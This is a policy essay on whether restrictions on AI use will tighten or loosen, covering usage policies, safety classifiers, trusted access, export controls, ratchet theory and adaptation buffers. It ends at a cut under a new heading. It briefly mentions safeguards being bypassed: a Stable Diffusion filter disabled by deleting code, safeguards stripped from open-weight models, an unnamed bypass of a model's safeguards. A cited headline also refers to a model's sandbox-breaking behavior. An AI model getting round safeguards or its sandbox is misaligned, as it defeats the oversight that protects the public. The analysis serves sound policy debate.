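# Will restrictions on AI use tighten or loosen over time?

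## What counts as a restriction on AI use

A restriction on AI use is any rule or mechanism that stops some people from using an AI model for some purpose. AI companies set restrictions through their terms for customers and the safeguards they build into their products, and governments set them by law. The most serious worry is that a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, but restrictions also cover pornography, hiring decisions and election campaigns.

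Restrictions on AI use could tighten or loosen. More capable models can do more harm, which is a reason to restrict them further. But the case for restrictions could weaken as defenses improve and safeguards get better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, and competitors may soon sell a capability that one company restricts. Any forecast also depends on what one counts as a restriction and how one measures it.

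Some rules about AI fall outside the definition. European Union law now requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio and text (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This creates work for companies but doesn't stop anyone from generating the content. The US controls on selling AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are harder to classify. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) treats them as another way to limit misuse, but they mainly limit who can build and run large models and place few limits on what users may ask of those models.

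### The layers of restriction

The broadest layer is the usage policy, a company's written rules on what its customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the American company's Claude models, has fifteen groups of outright prohibitions, including on weapons, malware, surveillance and sexually explicit content. In eleven other areas, including medical diagnosis, credit and housing, Anthropic allows use only if a qualified person reviews the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it and the person affected knows that AI played a part. A landlord, for example, may not have the model reject tenants without human review. Written rules don't stop customers who ignore them unless the company catches them, so Anthropic also monitors use and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects of breaking the rules.

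A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests itself, without a separate filter. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant for security professionals that refuses less than the model ordinary users get. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* quotes the company's description of the variant as "trained to be cyber-permissive".

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests and answers and block or reroute those they classify as dangerous. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 is triggered, Anthropic's system passes the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic calls this a "fallback" in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Such classifiers protect only models that the company runs on its own computers. Anderljung and Hazell note that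 users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Account and identity checks restrict people rather than requests. Individuals who want OpenAI's more sensitive cybersecurity capabilities must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who do not comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access.

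Such checks usually control entry to a trusted access program, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A program like this is a new restriction on most users if everyone previously had the less restricted model, but a loosening for a few if nobody did.

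Statutes are restrictions that the state enforces. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Under the conditions Jarovsky quotes, a provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it. A general image generator with good filters therefore stays legal, and the statute works largely by making companies maintain safeguards.

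Export controls forbid supplying an item abroad without a government's permission. They can apply to AI models as well as chips. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the United States applied them to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that both models were available again by 1 July with a new classifier.

### What a restriction costs

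All these layers face the same difficulty, which is that much of what a model can do is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives two examples to explain why a classifier cannot easily sort good biology from bad. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, the wording of a request may give no sign of the user's intent. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network, who could be an intruder or the person responsible for defending it.

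A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. False positives can be mistakes or deliberate choices. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless, so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones. The company judged that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

Anderljung and Hazell use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the problem that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. They propose judging a restriction by the product of two ratios.

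*Value Ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

*Targetedness Ratio* = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

Their prose at one point inverts the second ratio, but only the version in the equation fits the argument. The product equals the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value that it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction is better than no restriction.

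As a hypothetical example, suppose a model receives a million biology questions, ten of them from people planning harm, and the average misuse does 50,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate answer does good. The Value Ratio is then about 0.5. A classifier that flags nine of the ten misuses and 5% of the other questions is 18 times as likely to flag a misuse as a legitimate question. If flagging stops a misuse completely but costs a legitimate user only half the value of the answer, because a weaker model responds instead, the 18 doubles to 36. Multiplying 36 by the Value Ratio gives 18, which means the restriction prevents 18 times as much harm as the value it removes, so it is well worth having. Yet it also flags more than 5,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. When misuse is rare, even a good safeguard will mostly affect legitimate users, so a large number of false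 positives does not by itself show that a restriction is too tight.

A much blunter classifier might catch all ten misuses and 95% of the legitimate questions. The product would fall to about 1.05, so the classifier would seem barely worth using. But if each misuse were a thousand times more harmful, the blunt classifier would be the better choice, because the one extra misuse it stops would outweigh all the extra answers it spoils. The ratio would still favor the narrow one. A company can therefore use the framework to judge whether a restriction is better than none, but it is a poor guide to how tight the restriction should be, especially when the possible harm is catastrophic.

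There are also no good estimates of how many people would try to build a weapon with a given model, or of the average harm they would do. A restriction's effect on misuse depends on what other models are available. When someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* that every model it tried could, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result, but if it is right, blocking that task on Fable 5 prevented very little misuse.

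Anderljung and Hazell prefer to limit the harm after a misuse, or punish the person responsible, where that works, because those measures can take more of the facts into account. Their summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, gives the example of a rule against any text about violence, which would also stop a novelist. They think restrictions on a capability make most sense when the harm is especially large, when later measures do not work well alone, and when the restriction can be well targeted. These conditions can change over time, and not necessarily in the same direction.

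### Four measures of tightness

People who say that restrictions are tightening may mean that the rules cover more purposes or shut out more people, that safeguards block more requests, or that the penalties have become more severe.

Restrictions on purposes can be measured by counting the entries in a usage policy or statute, but this gives a ban on cruelty toward AI models, which Anthropic's policy now contains, the same weight as a ban on nerve agents. The number of people shut out depends mostly on trusted access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 only about 40 organizations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its own cyber tools to a wider set of verified users. Companies can most easily measure blocked requests, and the number can change quickly. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests,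 as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The number can also be misleading, because it falls when people give up asking.

Penalties vary widely in severity. In the mildest cases, a user gets an answer from a weaker model, and Anthropic states that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. However, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any answer begins, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A large company that violates the EU's ban on sexual images risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

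These measures can move in opposite directions. In January, a hypothetical company's policy for its chemistry model forbids help with explosives and nerve agents. Only 200 approved laboratories may use the model, the classifier blocks 40 of every 1,000 requests, and the only penalty is a refusal. By December, the company has also forbidden help with illegal drugs and begun banning repeat offenders for life, but it has opened the model to any adult with an ID and blocks only 5 of every 1,000 requests. The rules now cover more purposes and carry a harsher penalty, but they exclude far fewer people and block a much smaller share of requests. Calling them "tighter" or "looser" overall would leave out most of these changes.

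The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law in force since 27 July, both added the ban on sexual images and postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems.

### Fixed capabilities and newest models

The EU's ban on sexual images covers a fixed capability. It applies to both crude phone apps and frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and it will still apply when the technology is old and trivial.

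Other restrictions on the same subject vary with how advanced the model is. OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has a Blue tier, for which individuals can apply, and a Red tier for approved organizations only. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models such as GPT-5.5, but on the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red reduces the standard safeguards. Anthropic's biology safeguards work similarly. Opus 5.5's classifiers pass dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which is less capable and does not pass biology requests to another model.

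This is suggestive, but evidence from a single point in time cannot show that the threshold for restriction moves. Opus 5 is exempt from the fallback because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks, not because Anthropic lifted an earlier restriction. Two different rules could explain the current restrictions. If Anthropic restricts every model above some absolute level of danger, Opus 5.5 will stay restricted permanently, as will nearly every model released after it. If Anthropic restricts only models that are ahead of the field, Opus 5.5 should lose its fallback once better models are common.

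### Ratchet, relaxation and moving boundary

Most of the restrictions at issue begin with an alarm, such as an attack or a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its makers expected. Measuring what follows requires knowing the level of restriction before the alarm, at its highest point, and after the alarm has passed. The residue is the part of the increase that remains at the end. If a classifier blocked 1% of requests before an alarm, 20% at the peak and 6% a year after it passed, the residue is five percentage points, or about a quarter of the rise.

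In a ratchet, restrictions tighten after an alarm and never loosen all the way back. One such case is weak evidence of a ratchet, but a series of alarms, each starting from stricter restrictions than the last, would be strong evidence. In a relaxation, restrictions return to roughly where they began, or become looser, as the danger becomes manageable or the capability becomes common. With a moving boundary, restrictions on any given capability fade while similar restrictions are applied to the newest capabilities.

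Restrictions on the newest models don't show whether AI use is subject to a ratchet, where restrictions stay once imposed, or a moving boundary, where older capabilities are freed as newer ones are restricted. The newest models are restricted in both cases. Distinguishing the two also requires tracking how restrictions on a single capability change as it ages.

| Pattern | A given capability as it ages | The most capable models of each year |
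|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Stays restricted | Stay restricted, or more so |
| Relaxation | Becomes freer | Become freer |
| Moving boundary | Becomes freer | Stay restricted |

Each of the four measures needs its own score. If a company lifts a blanket block on a subject but starts asking for a passport, it has loosened on blocked requests, while the identity check is a residue that still excludes some people. A restriction that persists while the danger persists fits all three patterns, so it counts toward a ratchet only if it remains in place after the danger has become manageable or the capability has become common elsewhere.

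## The case that restrictions accumulate

The idea of a ratchet comes from work on the growth of the US government. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that wars and depressions made the government permanently bigger, because it gave up only part of the power it gained in each emergency. If restrictions on AI use follow the same pattern, some of those imposed after each serious attack or alarming new model will remain, and the total will grow.

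### Higgs's ratchet

In a passage that Lanke (2014) reproduces, Higgs divides each episode into five stages: normality before the crisis, when government grows slowly; expansion, when it jumps in size; maturity, when it holds its new size for a while; retrenchment, when it shrinks; and normality after the crisis, when slow growth resumes. This is a ratchet only if retrenchment leaves government larger than it would have been by then without the crisis. Government also has to stay larger for a long time, or the crisis was only a temporary disturbance.

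This makes the definition of residue stricter, because some of the restriction that remains after an alarm might have come anyway. The hypothetical classifier in the previous section blocked 1% of requests before an alarm and 6% one year after the alarm had passed. If the company was already tightening slowly and would have reached 3% with no alarm, the alarm accounts for only three of those five percentage points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the alarm, so the estimate depends on how the earlier trend is extended, and most AI restrictions are too new to have much of a trend.

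Residue can also be hard to count. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* lists new personnel, agencies, statutes and court decisions among the ways people exploit a crisis, and any of these can outlast it. One of Higgs's examples is the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the president regulate dealings in gold and foreign exchange. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks. Someone who counted only the controls in force during the 1920s would have missed the act.

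Higgs also asks why governments take new powers in a crisis instead of simply spending more. A government at war can raise an army by hiring soldiers at market wages or by drafting them. He argues that democratic governments prefer the draft, price controls and requisitions because the taxes needed to pay full price would show voters what the policy costs. Restrictions on AI use appeal to governments for the same reason. Forbidding a use costs the treasury very little, and what people lose by going without the answers doesn't appear in any budget.

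He argues that retrenchment is incomplete partly because agencies and their beneficiaries defend what they have. He puts more weight on a change in beliefs, arguing that people who have lived under emergency controls and found the worst predictions wrong come to accept the controls.

### The historical evidence

Much of the criticism concerns government spending. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined US federal spending since 1800. After controlling for war-related spending and the correlation between one year's spending and the next, he could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Great Depression. Both occurred close to a lasting rise in the growth rate of spending, and he thought this rise was what needed explaining. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) is more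 favorable to the theory. It found that in rich countries between 1975 and 1998, government spending rose as a share of the economy during recessions and fell only part of the way back during expansions.

Sweden is a disputed case. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that it avoided both world wars and still has one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib (2014) that the Second World War had raised the Swedish government's share of national product by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States, so Sweden had gone through the crisis even though it didn't fight. Cowen replied that Swedish spending then returned to its long-run trend, which contradicts Higgs. Looking at the same chart, Caplan saw a trend that steepened in the 1930s and only a partial retrenchment after the war.

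Higgs thinks spending is the wrong thing to measure. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), he complains that economists ignore the institutional and ideological legacies of emergencies because these leave no convenient data. He cites a biography of Henry Stimson, US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, according to which wartime service gave a generation of educated Americans a lasting taste for power. He may well be right, but counting such legacies as evidence makes the theory difficult to test, since a determined historian could probably find one after any crisis.

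Studies of regulation bear more directly on AI restrictions, but they disagree. *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015) looked at all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government, which is roughly what Higgs would expect. *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016) looked at economic crises in 70 countries and found mostly insignificant effects, though inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over the next ten years. Galasso found that after economic crises, governments in 25 rich countries loosened regulation of product markets and tightened regulation of financial markets.

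These results may differ because people blame different things for each crisis. A long inflation can discredit the controls a country already has, while a war or a bank failure makes people want new ones. Most AI alarms probably also make people want new controls, because they involve somebody doing harm with a model that, in hindsight, was too easy to use.

### Why restrictions might stay

Regulators have more to fear from a visible disaster than from a missed benefit, an argument that critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have made for decades. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* contrasts the child who dies from an approved drug, whose parents appear on television, with the patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls wrongly delayed approvals "usually a media non-event". Another Cato Institute article describes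 the "drug lag" of the 1970s, when the United States was the 51st country to approve rifampin for tuberculosis and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. Yet according to an FDA oral history, the sharpest criticism at a 1974 congressional hearing came from reviewers who complained of pressure to approve drugs they thought unsafe.

These sources argue for a weaker FDA, but the asymmetry they describe is plausible. It has limits because the victims of delay are sometimes identifiable and organized. In 2016 Cato criticized the FDA for withholding eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency approved it that September, after patients' families had campaigned for it.

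When an AI model refuses a biologist's question, the loss is only partly hidden. Nobody will report on the vaccine she might have made, but she knows the model refused her and can switch to another company's. The asymmetry should therefore be weaker for AI companies than for government agencies, although Anthropic still launched Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked.

Rules also give some people an interest in keeping them. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) reviews research on why democracies adopt more policies than they abolish, and one explanation is that "rules breed rules". The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, ran to 906 pages, and officials then wrote about 10,000 pages of regulations to implement it. Regulated companies may defend rules too. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (GW Regulatory Studies Center,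 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's observation that compliance costs can protect established firms from new competitors. An AI company that already has good classifiers and staff who vet customers could easily meet a legal requirement to have them. A small competitor might not be able to afford them, and a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could not comply at all.

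Few officials check whether old rules are still needed. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) examined its own record in *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely*, a rule it issued in January 2021. It had never edited 85% of its regulations from before 1990, and more than fifty provisions still required people to submit paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate. After a 2011 presidential order to review existing rules, the department planned 83 reviews for 2012 and had finished 33 by the end of August 2013. It issued 247 new rules in the period between the order and that date. HHS quotes a legal scholar who explains that agencies seldom get blamed for skipping a review, and that career staff have little wish to find their own agency's work unnecessary.

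The department's remedy was a rule that would make most of its regulations expire unless it reviewed them, generally every ten years. The American Hospital Association's *HHS withdraws rule on retrospective review of regulations* (2022) reports that HHS, by then under a new administration, withdrew the rule before it took effect. The association, whose members have to follow many of those regulations, supported the withdrawal because it thought the public would have too little say in the reviews. HHS had been arguing for its own proposal, and a regulation that nobody has edited since 1985 may still be a good one.

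Unnecessary restrictions are less likely to persist through neglect in AI safeguards, because a company can retrain a classifier in weeks and its paying customers complain when it blocks too much. They are more likely to persist in statutes and in the long lists in usage policies, where a prohibition may annoy too few people for anyone to remove it.

Even a government that wants fewer rules can find the existing ones hard to remove. In 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to eliminate ten regulations for each new one. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, counted 646 deregulatory actions against five significant new regulations in its *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that 428 of the 646 were guidance documents, policy letters and similar documents, and that most of the others deleted obsolete text, such as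 rules for tobacco programs that Congress had ended more than twenty years earlier. A later count by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) found that the use of words such as "shall" and "must" in the federal code had fallen by only 0.87% after a year. However, Crews (2026) reports in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* that agencies issued 24.8% fewer final rules in 2025 than in 2024. One year is also a short test, since repealing a regulation properly can take longer.

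Finally, technology keeps producing new things to restrict. Hinterleitner and colleagues note that the car brought the problem of road safety and the internet brought cyberattacks. They describe a way to measure how much of a field governments have covered. It pairs every target (such as a pollutant) with every policy instrument (such as a limit or a tax) and calculates the share of pairs in use. For Italian environmental policy, that share rose from 5% in 1976 to 37% in 2018. Across 21 rich countries, the average rose fivefold between 1976 and 2020. More capable AI models will very likely bring new dangers in the same way.

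This last mechanism can't produce a ratchet by itself. If old restrictions lapse as quickly as new ones arrive, the boundary moves but restrictions don't accumulate. Counts of rules can also be a misleading measure of how much people may do because, as Hinterleitner and colleagues point out, liberalization usually brings more rules. A country that legalizes prostitution starts to regulate it as an industry, and many countries that decriminalized abortion wrote detailed conditions for it. Similarly, a trusted access program needs application forms and identity checks that a flat ban doesn't, but it gives more people access.

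### Leicht's argument that AI will be locked down

Higgs's mechanisms are general, but the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in his August 2026 essay *Locked Down* that they should be especially strong for AI. He expects the US government to take control, step by step, of who may release, host and use the most capable models. He dislikes this prospect and would accept a good deal more misuse in return for wider access.

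Leicht starts from the premise that states do not tolerate dangerous capabilities in private hands. They took control of tanks, missiles and supercomputers, and he writes that US officials accepted even Fable 5 only after long negotiations about its classifiers. Developers of open-weight models cannot offer the same assurance, because users can remove the safeguards with further training.

This premise is too strong as a general claim about states. The United States tolerates hundreds of millions of privately owned guns. How much a government will tolerate seems to depend on how many people one user could kill and how well the legitimate users are organized. The premise is most convincing for help with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It is less convincing for help with finding software flaws, because defenders need to find them too. The export controls of June 2026 applied to two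 Anthropic models, although according to Anthropic, other models could exploit the same software flaw.

The next premise is that AI, unlike most software, depends on things a state can control. Frontier models need enormous data centers, advanced chips and a great deal of capital. Leicht concedes that governments failed to control cryptography, but he thinks that technology was unusually hard to grasp. He adds that a government could use the best AI systems to watch for competitors and monitor chip use, which would help it keep control of AI.

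This argument is good for the newest models but weaker for older capabilities. Closing a data center does not recover model weights that people have already downloaded. Leicht himself expects that, if nobody intervenes, today's most dangerous capabilities will eventually run on consumer hardware. He also notes that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which puts their developers outside direct American control. The self-maintaining surveillance he describes might keep older capabilities under control, but no government has yet shown that it can do this. Without such surveillance, his argument supports the moving boundary rather than the ratchet, because governments would tightly control the newest models but gradually lose control of older capabilities.

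Leicht's remaining premise, the closest to Higgs's argument, is that officials overreach, face protest and partly back down, "but something usually sticks". When David Sacks, then the best-placed opponent of regulation, fought an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, he won only a short delay and a cut in the time the government had to consider new models. Leicht expects even a voluntary review to become a real restriction, because officials who see a model four weeks before its release can delay it without forbidding it, by asking for another test and taking a few extra days to reply. He thinks that after the export controls on Fable 5, no sensible developer would release a frontier model without asking the government first.

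If that is right, companies and officials have changed what they take for granted, which is the kind of residue Higgs has in mind. But Leicht's cases all come from a few months of 2026, when the dangers that prompted the restrictions had not passed, so they show only that restrictions can outlast protest, not that they outlast the reasons for them. A half-reversed measure may also be on its way to full reversal, so we cannot yet tell from these cases whether restrictions are ratcheting up or slowly relaxing.

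### Rules that governments did remove

The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites transport and telecommunications in the 1970s and 1980s as proof that governments can deregulate. US airlines are the best-known case. The Civil Aeronautics Board had decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. In 1978, Congress passed a law to end those controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

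Airlines that flew only within Texas or California were outside the board's control and charged much less for similar distances, so anyone could see how much the rules raised fares. The rules governed prices and competition, and Congress kept the federal safety rules, so a politician who voted for abolition did not risk being blamed for a plane crash. The AI restrictions most likely to be abolished too are those on uses that could not plausibly cause a disaster, particularly where a competitor already permits the use and nothing terrible has happened.

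Security rules can disappear as well. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards set security requirements for American plants that held dangerous chemicals. Congress let the legal authority for them expire in July 2023, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center recounts, and the Department of Homeland Security later removed the defunct rules and claimed the savings. The chemicals were no less dangerous, but the program had an expiry date, so it ended through legislative inaction, which normally leaves a rule in place. Whether an AI statute has an expiry date may therefore be a better predictor of its future than how much alarm led to its passage.

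### What would refute the ratchet

The view that restrictions accumulate would be wrong if restrictions on a given capability regularly fell back to their earlier trend once the danger had become manageable or the capability common. AI help with finding software flaws would be a suitable test. It would count against the view if, two or three years after an alarm, ordinary users could again get this help from new models without special vetting, blocked requests had returned to their earlier trend, and governments had repealed the powers they took. One such reversal could be luck, as the lapse of one chemical program was, but several in a row, without expiry dates to force them, would be very hard to reconcile with the view.

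The less visible residue needs a different test, because Higgs's defenders could otherwise always claim it exists. If emergency powers and habits persist, we should expect officials to use them again, as Roosevelt did with the act of 1917. In the next AI alarm, they would act faster and use authority they acquired in the last one. If they instead have to seek new authority each time, and companies release models without asking permission until they do, then there was little or no hidden residue.

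## The case that restrictions loosen as defenses improve

On the relaxation view, a restriction on AI use is a temporary measure. It is justified while few people have a dangerous capability and nobody has prepared for it. Later, more attackers can get the capability elsewhere, so the restriction stops fewer of them. Defenders have also had time to prepare, so the attacks it does stop would have done less damage. If the restriction still hinders legitimate users about as much as before, it eventually does more harm than good, and they have good reason to press for its removal.

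### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between restricting the newest models and restricting a fixed capability, such as help with engineering smallpox in a garage. The first model with such a capability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner writes that a couple of years after a task needs a world-class computing cluster, it can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

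*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A rule covering every model trained with at least as much computing as GPT-3 would have applied to hardly anyone but OpenAI in 2020 and to about thirty developers in 2024.

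Toner expects a permanent restriction on a fixed AI capability to become more invasive and less effective every year. She compares it to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner still thinks the danger is real. She proposes building defenses during the "adaptation buffer," her term for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they could help power companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile masks and develop broad-spectrum antivirals. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

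Delaying wide release lengthens a buffer, and so does forecasting the capability earlier, which restricts nobody. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If the buffer lasts a couple of years, most of it has passed.

### Adaptation and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues describe how AI causes harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions act on the first two steps. Societal adaptation means reducing the damage from a capability that has already spread, so it acts on the other three. For example, a criminal might use AI to write an email meant to trick a particular employee into giving up a password. Her company can make staff contact details harder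 to find (avoidance), train her to recognize the trick (defense), and keep false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy). These measures work equally well whether the email came from an open-weight model or from one whose developer enforces a usage policy.

Resilience here means a society's capacity to adapt. To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then start again. This can be slow. Countries took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

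In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite fuzzers as evidence that resilience has worked before. Fuzzers are programs that feed other software malformed input until something breaks. Anyone could download these programs, which for years have found flaws on a scale no human could match. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet was less secure, and that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

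The comparison with fuzzers is reassuring about finding flaws, but AI agents can increasingly plan and carry out a break-in, which a fuzzer cannot do. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials whether or not AI played any part.

### Disagreement over temporary restrictions

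All three works allow for temporary restrictions. Toner values the existing lag before developers release open equivalents of the best models, and would support limited efforts to extend it. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually, to give society time to adapt. They see restrictions and adaptation as complements, and think that rules aimed at the most capable models may stay workable after rules aimed at a fixed level of capability have failed.

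Kapoor and Narayanan are more reluctant to support restrictions. They consider a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they rank voluntary testing before release as a mild measure. But they think publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government determined to withhold a capability would have to restrict open-weight models, and then paid access to capable models, because people could get the capability from any source that remained. They therefore ask supporters of restrictions to state in advance where they would stop.

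Part of this disagreement is about the length of the buffer. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate in *Beyond Glasswing* that open-weight models lag by about eight months. That may be long enough to patch the most widely used software, but it is probably too short for a hospital to replace old equipment or train security staff. The rest is about politics. Toner's delays are useful only if they stay short, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a government with the power to impose delays would stop at short ones.

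Ee and Kraprayoon, writing about Project Glasswing, add that a buffer is worthless if nobody uses it. Through the project, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of organizations so that they could fix their own software first. Ee and Kraprayoon base their warning on China's response to Covid-19. Lockdowns kept the virus out for about two years, but Chinese vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the controls ended. Hospitals and water utilities could be similarly unprepared when AI restrictions end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

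### When a restriction stops being worth its cost

An invented model shows how the argument works.

*Harm prevented* = attempts × loss per attempt × (1 − share stopped by defenses) × (1 − share of attackers with an equal alternative)

Suppose that without the restriction, attackers would attempt 100 attacks a year using a certain model, and that the restriction costs legitimate users $300 million a year in lost benefits.

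| Loss per attempt | Stopped by defenses | Attackers with an equal alternative | Harm prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.2 | 0.1 | $720 million | Keep the restriction |
| $10 million | 0.7 | 0.6 | $120 million | Lift it |
| $50 million | 0.7 | 0.6 | $600 million | Keep it |

Between the first row and the second, defenses improve and the capability spreads, so the restriction should go. In the third row, each successful attack does five times as much damage, perhaps because more of the economy depends on the systems under attack, and the same defenses are no longer enough. They would have to stop 85% of attempts before the restriction did as much harm as good. Better defenses therefore justify loosening a restriction only if they improve faster than the possible damage grows.

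The model assumes that the restriction stops every attacker who lacks an equal alternative and has no effect on the others. It holds the number of attempts fixed, although easier attacks would probably tempt more people. It also uses an average loss, so a hundred moderate break-ins count the same as one catastrophe with the same total loss.

Treating the two shares as independent probably exaggerates the harm prevented. Skilled attackers are more likely to have another model and also more likely to get past defenses, so a restriction mostly stops people whom the defenses would have caught. In the second row, 40 of the 100 attackers have no alternative. If defenses stop 36 of those 40 and 34 of the other 60, they still stop 70% overall, but the restriction prevents only four successful attacks, which would have caused $40 million in harm.

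Holding the cost fixed at $300 million errs in the other direction, since legitimate users can often switch to the same alternatives as attackers. If 60% of them switched and lost nothing, the lost benefit would fall to $120 million and the restriction in the second row would break even. A restriction that everyone can avoid does little good or harm. Better defenses reduce a restriction's value without reducing its cost, so they are a stronger reason to lift it than a rival model is.

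Developers have begun to use similar reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Chinese company Z.AI, sets out how a developer should decide whether to release a model's weights. Under the framework, the same capability may be too dangerous to release or safe enough, depending on how resilient society is at the time. The paper cites Z.AI's model GLM-5.3, which the company gave first to vetted security partners for testing and then to other users before publishing the weights. The restriction was temporary, but it ended when Z.AI had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations, which does not show that defenders were ready.

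Judging each model against the alternatives can also let risk build up gradually, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to boiling a frog. Each release may add only a little risk beyond that of the models already available, then become one of the alternatives that justify the next release. The total risk can become unacceptable without any single decision looking reckless. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to periodically review the cumulative trend in risk.

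### Whom a restriction delays

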